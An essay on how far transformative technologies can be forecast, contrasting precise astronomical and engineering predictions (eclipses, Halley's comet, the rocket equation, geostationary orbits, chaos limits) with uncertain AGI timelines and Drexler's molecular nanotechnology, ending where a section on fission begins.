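# How far transformative technology can be predicted, and why physics, engineering and the science of mind differ

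## What a forecast of a technology can be about

Technological forecasting means predicting which devices people will be able to build, when, how well they will work and what will change as a result. Companies, armies and governments do it because factories, power stations and laws take years to prepare. A forecast in the strict sense is a statement about the future that someone can later mark right or wrong, or that carries a probability, so a claim as vague as "computers will change everything" is not a forecast.

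Forecasts can be far more precise about some subjects than others. On 2 August 2027 the Moon will completely cover the Sun for people in a strip of ground about 258 km wide. NASA's *Eclipses During 2027* puts the greatest eclipse at 10:07 Universal Time in Egypt, at 25.5° north and 33.2° east, where totality will last 6 minutes 23 seconds. Astronomers can also list the errors that remain. For the eclipse of August 2026, Espenak warned in *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12* that his calculation ignored the mountains and valleys along the Moon's edge, which might shift the limits of the path by 1 to 3 km and change the duration by 1 to 3 seconds.

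Specialists in artificial intelligence are much less certain about the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert's date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of arrival by 2039 and the same chance of arrival after 2065. The middle half of the experts' range is 26 years wide, compared with an uncertainty of seconds in the astronomer's prediction.

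### Four questions that people run together

A forecast of a technology can be about whether it is possible, when it will arrive, how well it will perform (its speed, cost, capacity or reliability), or what it will do to the world once it is in wide use. People who agree that a technology is possible can still disagree by centuries about when it will arrive. *When Will AI Be Created?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a 2009 exchange in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a self-improving, superhuman AI within one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allowed it, but thought "a few thousand years" more reasonable.

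The communications satellite shows how much the answers can differ for a single invention. In *Extra-Terrestrial Relays*, Arthur C. Clarke (1945) proposed relaying radio and television through stations that circle the Earth once every 24 hours and so stay above one spot on the equator. He was right that this was possible, and he had good grounds for thinking so, because the orbit follows from the law of gravity.

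His dates depended on what he expected of rockets. In a February letter to the same magazine, Clarke (1945) had placed the satellite "perhaps half a century ahead". By October he thought that rockets fast enough for orbit were "only a matter of years" away, and he expected atomic-powered ones within twenty years. The physics of orbits had not changed, but he had learned of atomic power, which he thought had brought space travel half a century closer. According to NASA, the first satellite of the kind, Syncom-3, went into service 19 years after the article. It was launched without atomic rockets.

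Clarke's prediction of the device itself was very inaccurate. He described a station with living quarters, laboratories and a crew relieved by a regular rocket service, and he expected an almost unlimited number of channels. Early Bird, the first commercial satellite in such an orbit, had no crew. According to SpaceNews, it launched in April 1965 and could handle 240 telephone circuits or one low-quality black-and-white television channel. Its 240 circuits were still a large increase over the 36 that the standard undersea cable carried.

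Nobody could have worked out the effects of communications satellites from the radius of an orbit. Clarke concluded that it was "hardly worth while" to put much effort into long-distance relay chains on the ground, but Early Bird, which had room for one television channel, could not take over the ground network of even one country. It did make live television across the Atlantic possible, and a multibillion-dollar industry grew from it, though by NASA's count it had supplied only 80 hours of television by the end of 1965.

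### Conditions and distributions

Clarke's calculation is a conditional forecast. It says that if someone puts a station into that orbit, the station will keep its place in the sky. An unconditional forecast says that something will happen, with no "if". The philosopher Karl Popper thought that people misunderstand how science uses the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he held scientific predictions to be typically conditional. In his view, an unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, combines a conditional prediction drawn from a law with a statement that the conditions hold. Similarly, a doctor who knows that scarlet fever produces a rash can predict that a patient will develop one only after diagnosing scarlet fever. With a technology, the condition still to be established is usually a fact about people, such as whether anyone will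 pay for the rocket.

People also drop the conditions when they repeat a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 2050 is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products.

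The definition matters just as much. The Institute counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperformed professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even with this definition, the experts were forecasting when most members of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Someone with a looser definition could give a much earlier date without disagreeing about the technology.

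A forecast of "2050" is a point forecast, a single value. A distribution spreads probability over all the possible values, and forecasters often summarise it with an interval. *Forecasting data and methods*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, illustrates this with a forecast of Australian beer production, in which each coming quarter has a band that should contain the true figure with a probability of 80%. The width of the band is part of the forecast. A ministry should plan differently for "2050, give or take a year" than for "2050, but quite possibly 2039 or 2065".

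### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About a tenth of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen, so someone who gave an event a 10% chance may still be an excellent forecaster if it happens. It takes many forecasts to judge how good a forecaster is.

The usual way to put a number on individual forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. Write the probability as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is (*p* − *o*)², so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that Anna gives an event 10%, Ben gives it 60%, and it happens. Anna scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it had not happened, Anna would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.36. A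 person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

Because the errors are squared, forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by stating a probability they don't believe. If the real chance is 10%, Anna does better on average over many such events, even though Ben scored far better on the one occasion when the event happened. Her average score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while Ben's is 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.34.

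Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A colleague who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one scores 0.01.

The first arrival of AGI, if it happens, will give each forecaster only one score. One score cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so any evidence that they deserve trust has to come from other questions that resolve more often.

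### What "transformative" means

Forecasts of a technology's effects are hard to score because someone must first decide what would count. A transformative technology is one whose effects on society are on the scale of electricity, industry or agriculture. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, uses the word for AI that would bring people into a "new, qualitatively unfamiliar future", which conveys the idea but is hard to judge a forecast against. Some forecasting questions instead use an economic threshold, counting AI as transformative if the world's real output in one year exceeds 115% of the highest earlier year. Anyone can check whether that has happened, but the threshold would miss a technology that changed politics or warfare without affecting output.

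Another approach is to rate technologies by the size of their effects, as the American statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver does with his Technological Richter Scale. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his definitions at length. The scale runs from 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, to 10, a technology that alters the fate of the planet. An invention that somebody pays for is a 4, Post-it notes are a low 6 and credit cards are a low 7. Candidates for the technology of the century, such as cars, electricity and the internet, are an 8, and fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press are a 9. Technologies count as "transformative" from about 8 upward. As with earthquakes, each step up is supposed to be ten times as large and a tenth as frequent.

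Silver has no equivalent of Charles Richter's seismographs, though, and can only rate technologies against examples. He put the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. Mowshowitz ran a poll that compared it with various 6s and moved it down to "at best a low 6". Because the scale is logarithmic, these two ratings of an existing technology differ by about a factor of ten.

The scale still helps separate a technology's effects from its arrival. In the 2026 survey, experts on average gave AI a 70% chance of reaching level 8 or higher by 2040 (35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10). Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. They evidently think AI could match electricity's effects without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI.

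### What a forecaster can reason from

Forecasts of technology can have four kinds of basis, and most combine more than one. One is an agreed theory, a body of laws that specialists share, stated in measurable quantities, from which they can calculate new cases such as future eclipses. Another is exploratory engineering, in which engineers use known laws to work out what devices are possible before the tools to build them exist, as Clarke did. This can show whether a device is possible and sometimes how well it could perform, but not when it will be built.

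A forecaster can get dates from a measured trend by plotting cost or speed against time and extending the line, without needing to know why the line has that shape. Popper objected that a trend, unlike a law, can change or reverse once the conditions that produced it change. A forecaster cannot tell from the plot alone that this is about to happen.

The remaining basis is judgement, where a person who knows the field names a date or a probability. Judgement is appealing in large part because it can address all four questions. Its value depends on what the person has had a chance to learn.

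### What makes a subject predictable

In *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* on R-bloggers, the statistician Rob Hyndman contrasts the time of tomorrow's sunrise, which people can forecast very precisely, with tomorrow's lottery numbers. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Forecasting* (2024), a reader's summary of his textbook, lists the factors he considers: how well forecasters understand the causes, how much data they have, how closely the future resembles the past, and whether the forecast can affect the outcome. Popper argued that long-range prophecy works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Together, these accounts and the research on expert intuition suggest five features of a predictable subject.

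1. Few variables matter. The timing of an eclipse depends almost wholly on the motions of the Sun, Moon and Earth. The date of a new machine can depend on budgets, materials, rival projects and the skill of particular engineers.
2. The laws are stable, so that whatever governs the system today will still govern it on the date of the forecast.
3. Nothing from outside interferes. Immense distances of empty space separate the solar system from other stars. MIRI's list of events that could hasten or delay AI includes the collapse of a society and a breakthrough in neuroscience.
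4. Forecasters get repeated feedback. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Astronomers will be able to check five eclipse predictions in 2027 alone.
5. No people react to the forecast. The Moon keeps its course whatever NASA publishes. A confident forecast of powerful AI may attract investors, who bring the date forward, or alarm a government into delaying it.

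Subjects have these features in different degrees. Household demand for electricity over the next few days involves millions of people, yet it is fairly easy to forecast because it depends mostly on temperature, suppliers hold long records, the seasonal pattern repeats, and hardly any household sees the forecast or acts on it. The features can also differ between questions about the same device. The motion of Clarke's satellite, once in orbit, was nearly as predictable as the Moon's, but its launch date depended on how much governments would spend on rockets, which they had not yet decided in 1945.

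## Gravity: what an agreed theory lets engineers compute

Under Newton's law of gravity, the standard example of an agreed theory, any two bodies attract each other with a force F = GMm/r², where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A forecaster who knows the planets' current positions and velocities can use the law to calculate the pull on each planet and how its motion will change over the next short step of time. She then repeats the calculation from the new positions, and can in this way predict a result unlike any she has seen before.

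### The return of Halley's comet

The English astronomer Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path. He concluded that they were one comet, which should return in about 1758. A biographical chapter from the National Academies quotes his worry in 1717 that one interval between visits had exceeded the other "by more than a year". By then he had widened his forecast to late 1758 or early 1759.

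Predicting the date more accurately required calculating the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on the comet throughout its orbit. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut did this with the astronomer Joseph de Lalande and the mathematician Nicole-Reine Lepaute. The work took them six months, according to the history-of-mathematics archive MacTutor. They found that the planets would make this orbit 618 days longer than the last one. Had the comet repeated its previous period, it would have returned in August 1757. On 14 November 1758 Clairaut announced that it would reach perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, on 15 April 1759. It reached perihelion on 13 March.

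The comet was therefore 33 days early, an error of about 0.1% of its orbital period of 76 and a half years. Anyone could have predicted most of that period by assuming that the old one would repeat, so it is fairer to judge Clairaut on his correction to it. He calculated 618 days, about 6% more than the true figure of 585.

He had also warned that the small quantities he had neglected might make a month's difference. History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley's Comet* counts his prediction as correct within that margin. Strictly, the comet came two days too early, since a month before 15 April is 15 March. The nineteenth-century historian Whewell gives the predicted date as 13 April, which would put the comet exactly at the one-month limit.

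Later astronomers reduced the error by calculating more carefully with the same law. For the next return, in 1835, Gustave de Pontécoulant predicted perihelion to within two days.

Halley's comet has most of the features that make a subject predictable. A handful of bodies determine its path, the law does not change, and predicting its return does not affect its course. Its main weakness is infrequent feedback, because most astronomers see only one return in a lifetime. But they could test the same law every clear night on the planets and their moons, and because they agreed on the theory, those tests also gave them confidence in predictions about a comet with only three recorded visits.

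### The rocket equation

The same laws of motion set the terms for leaving the Earth. Picture a rocket of mass m in empty space, far from any planet, that throws a little exhaust backwards at speed v_e relative to itself. The total momentum (mass times velocity) of rocket and exhaust has to stay the same, so the rocket gains as much forward momentum as the exhaust gains backward. If dm is the small change in the rocket's mass, which is negative, and dv the small gain in its speed, then

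m dv = −v_e dm, or dv = −v_e (dm/m).

Adding up these small gains from the loaded mass m0 to the final mass mf, when the propellant has run out, gives the rocket equation:

Δv = v_e ln(m0/mf).

Here Δv ("delta-v") is the total change in speed and ln is the natural logarithm. NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* gives the same derivation with nozzle pressure included. Rearranging the equation gives the mass ratio that a mission requires, m0/mf = e^(Δv/v_e), where e is about 2.718.

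An engineer now needs only two numbers to compute the mass ratio, the total speed the rocket must supply and its exhaust speed. Newton's law gives a speed of 7.8 km/s for a satellite 200 km up. Air resistance and the climb against gravity typically raise the total the rocket must supply to 9.4 km/s; *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization of Reusable Launch Vehicles for Different Propellants and Objectives* (2020) uses 9.5. *Ultra-Low Delta-v Objects and the Human Exploration of Asteroids* (2011) gives an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s for the RL-10 and J-2X, two American engines that burn hydrogen with oxygen. The mass ratio is then e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5.

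So the loaded rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much as what is left at the end, and 88% of it must be propellant. The other 12% has to cover the tanks, engines, structure and cargo, and NASA puts the cargo at only about 1% of the launch weight. With a poorer fuel, whose exhaust speed is 3 km/s, the ratio would rise from 8.5 to 23. Adding more propellant helps little. *Calculating a journey to Mars with introductory physics* (2026) shows that even with a ratio of 1,000, a rocket gains only about seven times its exhaust speed.

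The equation also applies to planets nobody has visited. *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult* (2018) considers a planet with ten times the Earth's mass and 1.7 times its radius, similar to one known to orbit another star. Its escape velocity is 27.1 km/s, compared with 11.2 km/s for the Earth. With an exhaust velocity of 4.4 km/s, and ignoring losses during ascent, the mass ratio needed to escape is about 13 for the Earth and about 470 for the other planet. Escaping the larger planet would probably require something better than chemical rockets.

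### What Tsiolkovskiy could and could not work out

Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy published the rocket equation in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), decades before anyone could use it to reach space. He had no engine to measure, so he estimated the exhaust speed from chemistry. He assumed that all the heat released by burning hydrogen in oxygen became motion, and got 5.7 km/s. A ship carrying three times its own mass in propellant has a mass ratio of 4, and 5.7 × ln 4 is 7.9 km/s. He concluded that such a ship would come close to orbital speed.

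A real hydrogen rocket needs about 7.5 times its final mass in propellant, so his figure was too low by a factor of 2.5. The equation was correct, but he assumed an exhaust speed that was 30% too high and, at that stage of the argument, left out gravity and air resistance. He knew about both problems. He called his energy figure "somewhat exaggerated", and later in the paper he calculated how much speed a rocket loses climbing against gravity.

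He could tell from all this that spaceflight was possible and roughly how large the rocket would have to be. He could not calculate who would build it or when, and didn't claim to. He wrote, "A thousand times more work than I have done must be invested".

He could not foresee how practical his own proposal would be either. In 1903 he thought that liquefying hydrogen posed no special difficulty. *Liquid Hydrogen as a Propulsion Fuel, 1945-1959* (Sloop, 1978) traces his growing doubts. In a paper written a year before his death in 1935, he judged hydrogen unsuitable because it had a low density and was hard to store. The RL-10 engine flew on liquid hydrogen in 1963. Chemistry fixed the energy in the fuel, but its usefulness depended on tanks, pumps and a supply of liquid hydrogen that other people had yet to develop.

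The American physicist Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which burned petrol instead of hydrogen, in March 1926. The flight lasted three seconds, according to Launius and Coopersmith's *The Origins of Liquid-Fueled Rockets*. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovskiy's paper. According to an editor's note to the English translation, the paper had little effect on rocket research worldwide because nobody translated it until much later, and Goddard repeated much of the work himself. The equation would have been true however long the delay.

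### The radius of Clarke's orbit

Clarke's proposal of 1945 needed one more calculation. A satellite stays above the same spot on the equator if it goes round in the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars, which is 23 hours 56 minutes 4 seconds, or 86,164 seconds. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the pull of gravity must equal the force that keeps the satellite on its circle:

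GMm/r² = 4π²mr/T², so r³ = GMT²/4π².

This is Kepler's third law: the cube of an orbit's radius is proportional to the square of its period. The satellite's mass m has cancelled out, so the radius is the same for a satellite of any mass. For the Earth, GM is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s², and r is about 42,200 km from the Earth's centre, or 35,786 km above the surface.

The Moon provides an independent check. It orbits at 384,400 km in 27.32 days, and the satellite must complete an orbit in 0.997 days, so the satellite's orbital radius should be 384,400 × (0.997/27.32)^(2/3), or about 42,300 km. The small difference arises mostly because the simple formula ignores the Moon's mass.

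The orbit's height also determines some of the system's performance. A satellite at that height is above the horizon for places up to 81° away from the point beneath it. Two satellites would leave gaps along the equator, but three, evenly spaced, can serve everywhere between about 72° north and 72° south. Radio waves take about a quarter of a second to go up and down again, so a person on the telephone waits at least about half a second for a reply, and better electronics cannot shorten that delay.

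Clarke gave the radius as 42,000 km, within half a percent of the correct value, and proposed three stations. Intelsat, the international consortium that owned Early Bird, completed worldwide coverage in 1969 with satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. The radius and the number of stations depended on stable laws and only a few variables, whereas his predictions of a crew and atomic rockets were guesses about what thousands of engineers would do.

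### Voyager's route and Voyager's pictures

In one case the theory did supply a date. In 1961 Michael Minovitch, a graduate student with a summer job at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, began calculating how a spacecraft could gain speed by passing close to a planet. Relative to the planet, the craft leaves at the same speed as it arrived, but in a new direction. The planet is also moving round the Sun (Jupiter at 13 km/s), so if its gravity bends the craft's path towards the planet's direction of travel, the craft gains speed relative to the Sun.

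Gary Flandro, another student at the laboratory, worked out in 1965 where the outer planets would be over the following decades. He found that a craft launched in the late 1970s could pass Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, with each planet bending its path towards the next. This arrangement of the planets recurs about every 175 years.

Engineers can use Kepler's third law to calculate how much time this would save. The direct route to Neptune that uses the least fuel is half of an ellipse that touches the orbits of Earth and Neptune. Neptune is 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so the average of the two distances is 15.5 times Earth's distance. A full circuit takes 15.5^(3/2), or 61 years, so the one-way trip takes about 30.5 years. Voyager 2 took 12 years, from August 1977 to August 1989.

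Flandro could calculate when the journey would be possible, but not whether anybody would pay for it. In the early 1970s NASA dropped its plan for a larger "Grand Tour" because of the cost and settled for the Voyager mission to Jupiter and Saturn. NASA extended Voyager 2's journey to Uranus and Neptune only after launch.

According to the laboratory, Voyager 2 arrived within about 100 km of its target at Neptune after travelling 7 billion km. Clairaut could only wait for his comet, but Voyager's navigators could track their craft by radio and fire its thrusters whenever it drifted. They needed to make these corrections because a close flyby magnifies any small error of aim. Human intervention usually makes a subject harder to forecast, but the navigators were intervening to make their forecast come true.

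In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler observed that scientists had predicted the quality of Voyager's pictures of Saturn's rings but not what they would show. He used this contrast to argue that engineers can foresee some devices even though scientists can't foresee their own discoveries. Voyager's designers could work out the quality years before launch using simple geometry. The sharper camera covered a square 0.42° wide with 800 rows of 800 dots, so at a distance of a million kilometres each dot would span about 9 km.

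Nobody had predicted the dark, spoke-like streaks across one of Saturn's rings, or that another, narrow ring would look braided. In Popper's view, nobody can predict knowledge of that kind before someone has it. Yet gravity accounts for much of the braided ring's shape, mainly through the pull of Prometheus, a small moon that Voyager 1 discovered on the same visit. Astronomers already had the right law but did not yet know about this moon.

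### Chaos and the Lyapunov time

Clairaut's successors reduced his error by working harder. Over long enough spans this stops being worthwhile, because the solar system is chaotic, meaning that two almost identical starting positions lead to futures that separate exponentially. The Lyapunov time, written τ, measures how fast. *Chaotic Disintegration of the Inner Solar System* (2014) defines it as the time in which the gap between two neighbouring orbits grows by a factor of e. A starting error δ becomes δe^(t/τ) after a time t. If ε is the largest error a forecaster can accept, the forecast is good until

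t = τ ln(ε/δ),

a limit that *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) calls the horizon of predictability.

The French astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the inner planets, from Mercury to Mars, have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Computers were then too slow to follow the planets through every revolution for long, so he averaged over the revolutions and calculated only how the shapes of the orbits slowly change. His equations had 153,824 terms, but he could advance them 500 years at a step and cover 200 million years in a few hours. Other researchers later confirmed the 5-million-year figure by calculating the orbits directly.

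Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, gives the example of a 15-metre error in the Earth's initial position. The error grows tenfold every 10 million years, so it is only about 150 metres after 10 million years, but after 100 million years it is 150 million km, about the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Measuring the initial position a thousand times more precisely, to within 1.5 cm, would delay this by only 30 million years.

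The orbit of Halley's comet is also chaotic, on a much shorter timescale, though specialists disagree about how short. *Chaotic Dynamics of Comet 1P/Halley; Lyapunov Exponent and Survival Time Expectancy* (2014) gives a Lyapunov time of about 70 years, and *On the dynamics of Comet 1P/Halley* (2019) gives 562 years. In *The Origin of Chaos in the Orbit of Comet 1P/Halley* (2016), Boekholt, Pelupessy and colleagues started pairs of simulated comets about 150 km apart and followed them until they were as far apart as the Earth and the Sun. This took around 4,000 years, which implies a Lyapunov time of about 300 years. They suspect that their result differs from the 70-year estimate partly because the two teams measured how fast the orbits separate in different ways.

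They also found that encounters with planets cause most of the growth in error. For about the next 3,000 years, Venus will contribute the most, because the comet will pass much closer to it than to Jupiter. The forecast for the next perihelion, on 28 July 2061, is still safe. Even if the Lyapunov time is only 70 years, an error in the comet's present position will not quite double by then.

Nobody can predict where the Earth will be in its orbit 200 million years from now, even though the inner planets have all five features of a predictable subject. A sixth feature is therefore needed, which is that small errors grow slowly compared with the length of the forecast. Eclipse predictions a decade ahead meet this condition because a decade is a tiny fraction of the 5 million years over which such errors grow.

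Some questions can still be answered for times far beyond the prediction horizon. *Diffusion as a Signature of Chaos* (2025) notes that astronomers think the shapes of the planets' orbits are stable over the life of the solar system, even though the planets' positions along them are not. For other questions, astronomers run many simulations from slightly different starting points and count the outcomes, which gives a distribution instead of a single forecast. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) estimates that the chance of the inner system becoming unstable is about 0.5% over the next 5 billion years and rises to 50% by 40 billion years, long after the Sun will have burned out.

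These probabilities depend heavily on the exact law of gravity. Einstein's theory makes Mercury's orbit turn 0.43 arcseconds a year faster than Newton's does (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Laskar ran 1,000 simulations of the next 5 billion years with this correction, and Mercury's orbit became very elongated in about 1% of them. In another 1,000 without it, more than half ended with an even more elongated orbit. The correction helps keep Mercury's orbit from turning in step with Jupiter's, which would stretch it until Mercury could collide with Venus.

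## Designing from known laws: possibility, dates, and the cases of fission and fusion

Engineers can choose to build something whose behaviour is easy to calculate, whereas astronomers have to take the solar system as they find it, including the motions they can't predict. In the third chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that this freedom of choice lets people know a good deal about machines that nobody can yet build. He later called the study of such machines exploratory engineering.

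### Drexler's argument

His reasoning has four steps.

1. A designer needs an inequality, not an exact truth. Suppose a beam must carry 10 tonnes, and the formula for its strength may be wrong by 10% for reasons nobody understands. A physicist may want to find those reasons. An engineer can design the beam for 15 tonnes, knowing that it will hold at least 13.5. In general, a part with calculated strength S and a possible error of a fraction e will bear a load L if S(1 − e) is greater than L.
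2. A designer can avoid what she doesn't understand. If one material behaves unpredictably, she can pick another. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler points out that when biologists have three theories of an animal's ancestry, at least two must be wrong, but when car engineers have three workable suspensions, they can use any of them.
3. If known laws cover everything the device does, and the margins exceed the errors, then the device would work. This holds even if the tools for making it don't exist, as they didn't for Tsiolkovskiy's rocket.
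4. The date and the cost do not follow, because they depend on what people decide to do and on how many difficulties they meet.

The argument depends most on the third step. A margin protects against errors in the quantities a designer has included in her calculation, but it may not protect against a process she has left out. Drexler tried to guard against overreach with strict rules. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes some of them from Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), including one that rules out any device needing materials stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. Drexler aimed only to find lower bounds on what a class of devices could achieve.

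Drexler used Leonardo da Vinci as an example of both success and failure. Leonardo could design sound machinery with gears because he understood how solid parts push on one another. His flying machines failed because neither he nor anyone else in the fifteenth century could calculate the forces of moving air. He did not know whether lift would exceed weight, so no design margin could help him.

His failure did not prove the machine was impossible either. Some of Leonardo's designs had flapping wings driven by the pilot's muscles. In 2010 a University of Toronto team flew such an aircraft, the Snowbird, for 19.3 seconds. It had carbon-fibre parts and a wingspan comparable to an airliner's.

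Drexler used the space shuttle as an example of the fourth step. Engineers had calculated that a winged craft could ride a rocket into orbit and glide home, and they trusted the calculation enough to put two astronauts aboard the first orbital flight. The flight succeeded in April 1981, but NASA had planned it for 1978 when President Nixon approved the project in 1972. NASA also expected about 50 flights a year but never managed more than nine, in 1985. It had to pay for the workforce and launch sites however few shuttles flew, so each flight cost far more than planned.

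Drexler admitted that he had no better method for his own subject. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what advances in molecular nanotechnology to expect by 2010. Drexler replied that he could calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery but not "the rate of progress of a research program". He still gave an estimate, saying that fifteen years, which meant 2007, "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications.

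### Molecular assemblers

The machinery that Gore asked about would build things by holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. In 1986 Drexler called these devices assemblers and imagined that they could build almost anything, including more assemblers. By 1992 he instead envisioned a desktop machine, about the size of a microwave oven, that would take in pure chemicals and turn out finished products. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes this shift away from swarms of microscopic assemblers.

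The best-known attack came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. His argument with Drexler appeared as four letters in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had objected that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He said his devices would bring whole molecules together, and their atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours.

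Smalley then changed his argument. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He argued that a chemist needs something like an enzyme to guide the atoms and get the right reaction reliably, and that enzymes need water, which rules out making silicon or steel. He expected the list of reactions that would work by position alone to be "a very, very short list". Drexler maintained that controlling the molecules' positions could replace the enzyme, because molecules that never meet can't react in unwanted ways. He expected each step to take about a millionth of a second and to be as reliable as a switch in a computer.

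Neither man had experimental results that could settle this. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the proposal in *Molecular Self-Assembly*, found that it used accepted science, and compared it with Tsiolkovskiy's work of 1903. But the committee noted that calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, or the best line of research towards them.

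Researchers have now done some of the missing experiments. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. The researchers stand tall molecules on a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip, and hold a flat silicon chip above them. A voltage strips a protective iodine atom from the carbon pair, leaving it ready to react. They then switch the voltage off and bring the chip towards the molecule, slightly closer on each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the chip. When they pull the chip back, the carbon pair breaks away from the molecule and stays on the chip.

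They used this procedure to place nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X. They also built two chains of four carbon atoms side by side, which takes four transfers. The four transfers had success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so a complete sequence would succeed about 70% of the time.

The work took place in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with no water or enzyme, so Smalley was wrong that controlled chemistry of this kind needs a liquid. He was partly right about unwanted reactions. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that on bare silicon the same tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The first team achieved its high success rates after covering the silicon with hydrogen and removing hydrogen atoms only where they wanted carbon to go.

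Blue and colleagues also found out what a margin is worth. They had calculated the strengths of two of the bonds that might break as the tool withdrew, and got 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts. Their model wasn't accurate enough to tell them which would break first. When they wanted a tool that only removed silicon, they replaced a germanium atom in it with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had to survive to 5.488 electronvolts, and they shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. This is Drexler's first step at work on a single bond. (With 163 attempts, a failure rate of up to about 2% could still have gone unnoticed.)

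The list of reactions is still short. The two papers cover placing carbon pairs, lengthening carbon chains, and removing silicon and hydrogen. The reactions are also far less reliable than a factory would need. If each step succeeds with probability p, a product that takes N steps comes out perfect with probability pᴺ. At 93% per step, a 100-step product would be perfect about once in 1,400 tries. For a million-step product to come out perfect half the time, the error rate per step would have to be below 0.7 per million, about 100,000 times lower than the 7% in the 100-step example.

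Error correction could relax this requirement. Blue and colleagues showed a simple version by picking up stray silicon atoms left by an earlier step. Speed is a separate problem. Cowie's team takes a microscope image after every approach, whereas Drexler's factory would perform a million operations a second. Automation may help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

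Drexler's claim about possibility has therefore held up better than his date. The economist Robin Hanson had separated the two in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 blog post. He thought that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, and that physical law allows manufacturing of this kind. But he argued that the method shows very little about how fast people will achieve it, because Drexler's conclusions are as consistent with several centuries of steady progress as with a sudden arrival. Hanson objected that Drexler nonetheless wrote as if the change would be abrupt, and that his only argument for this was that a finished nanofactory would work quickly. Hanson pointed out that jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, but that this didn't let the first industrial nation take over the world.

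Hanson's own forecast was not much firmer. He guessed that researchers had come 10 to 30% of the way since 1986 and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant rate, covering 30% of the distance in 27 years would leave another 63 years, and covering 10% would leave 243, so his lower limit of a century is longer than his figures imply. One reader replied that the estimate assumed humans would do the research, and that machine intelligence could speed it up.

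### Fission: a missing fact

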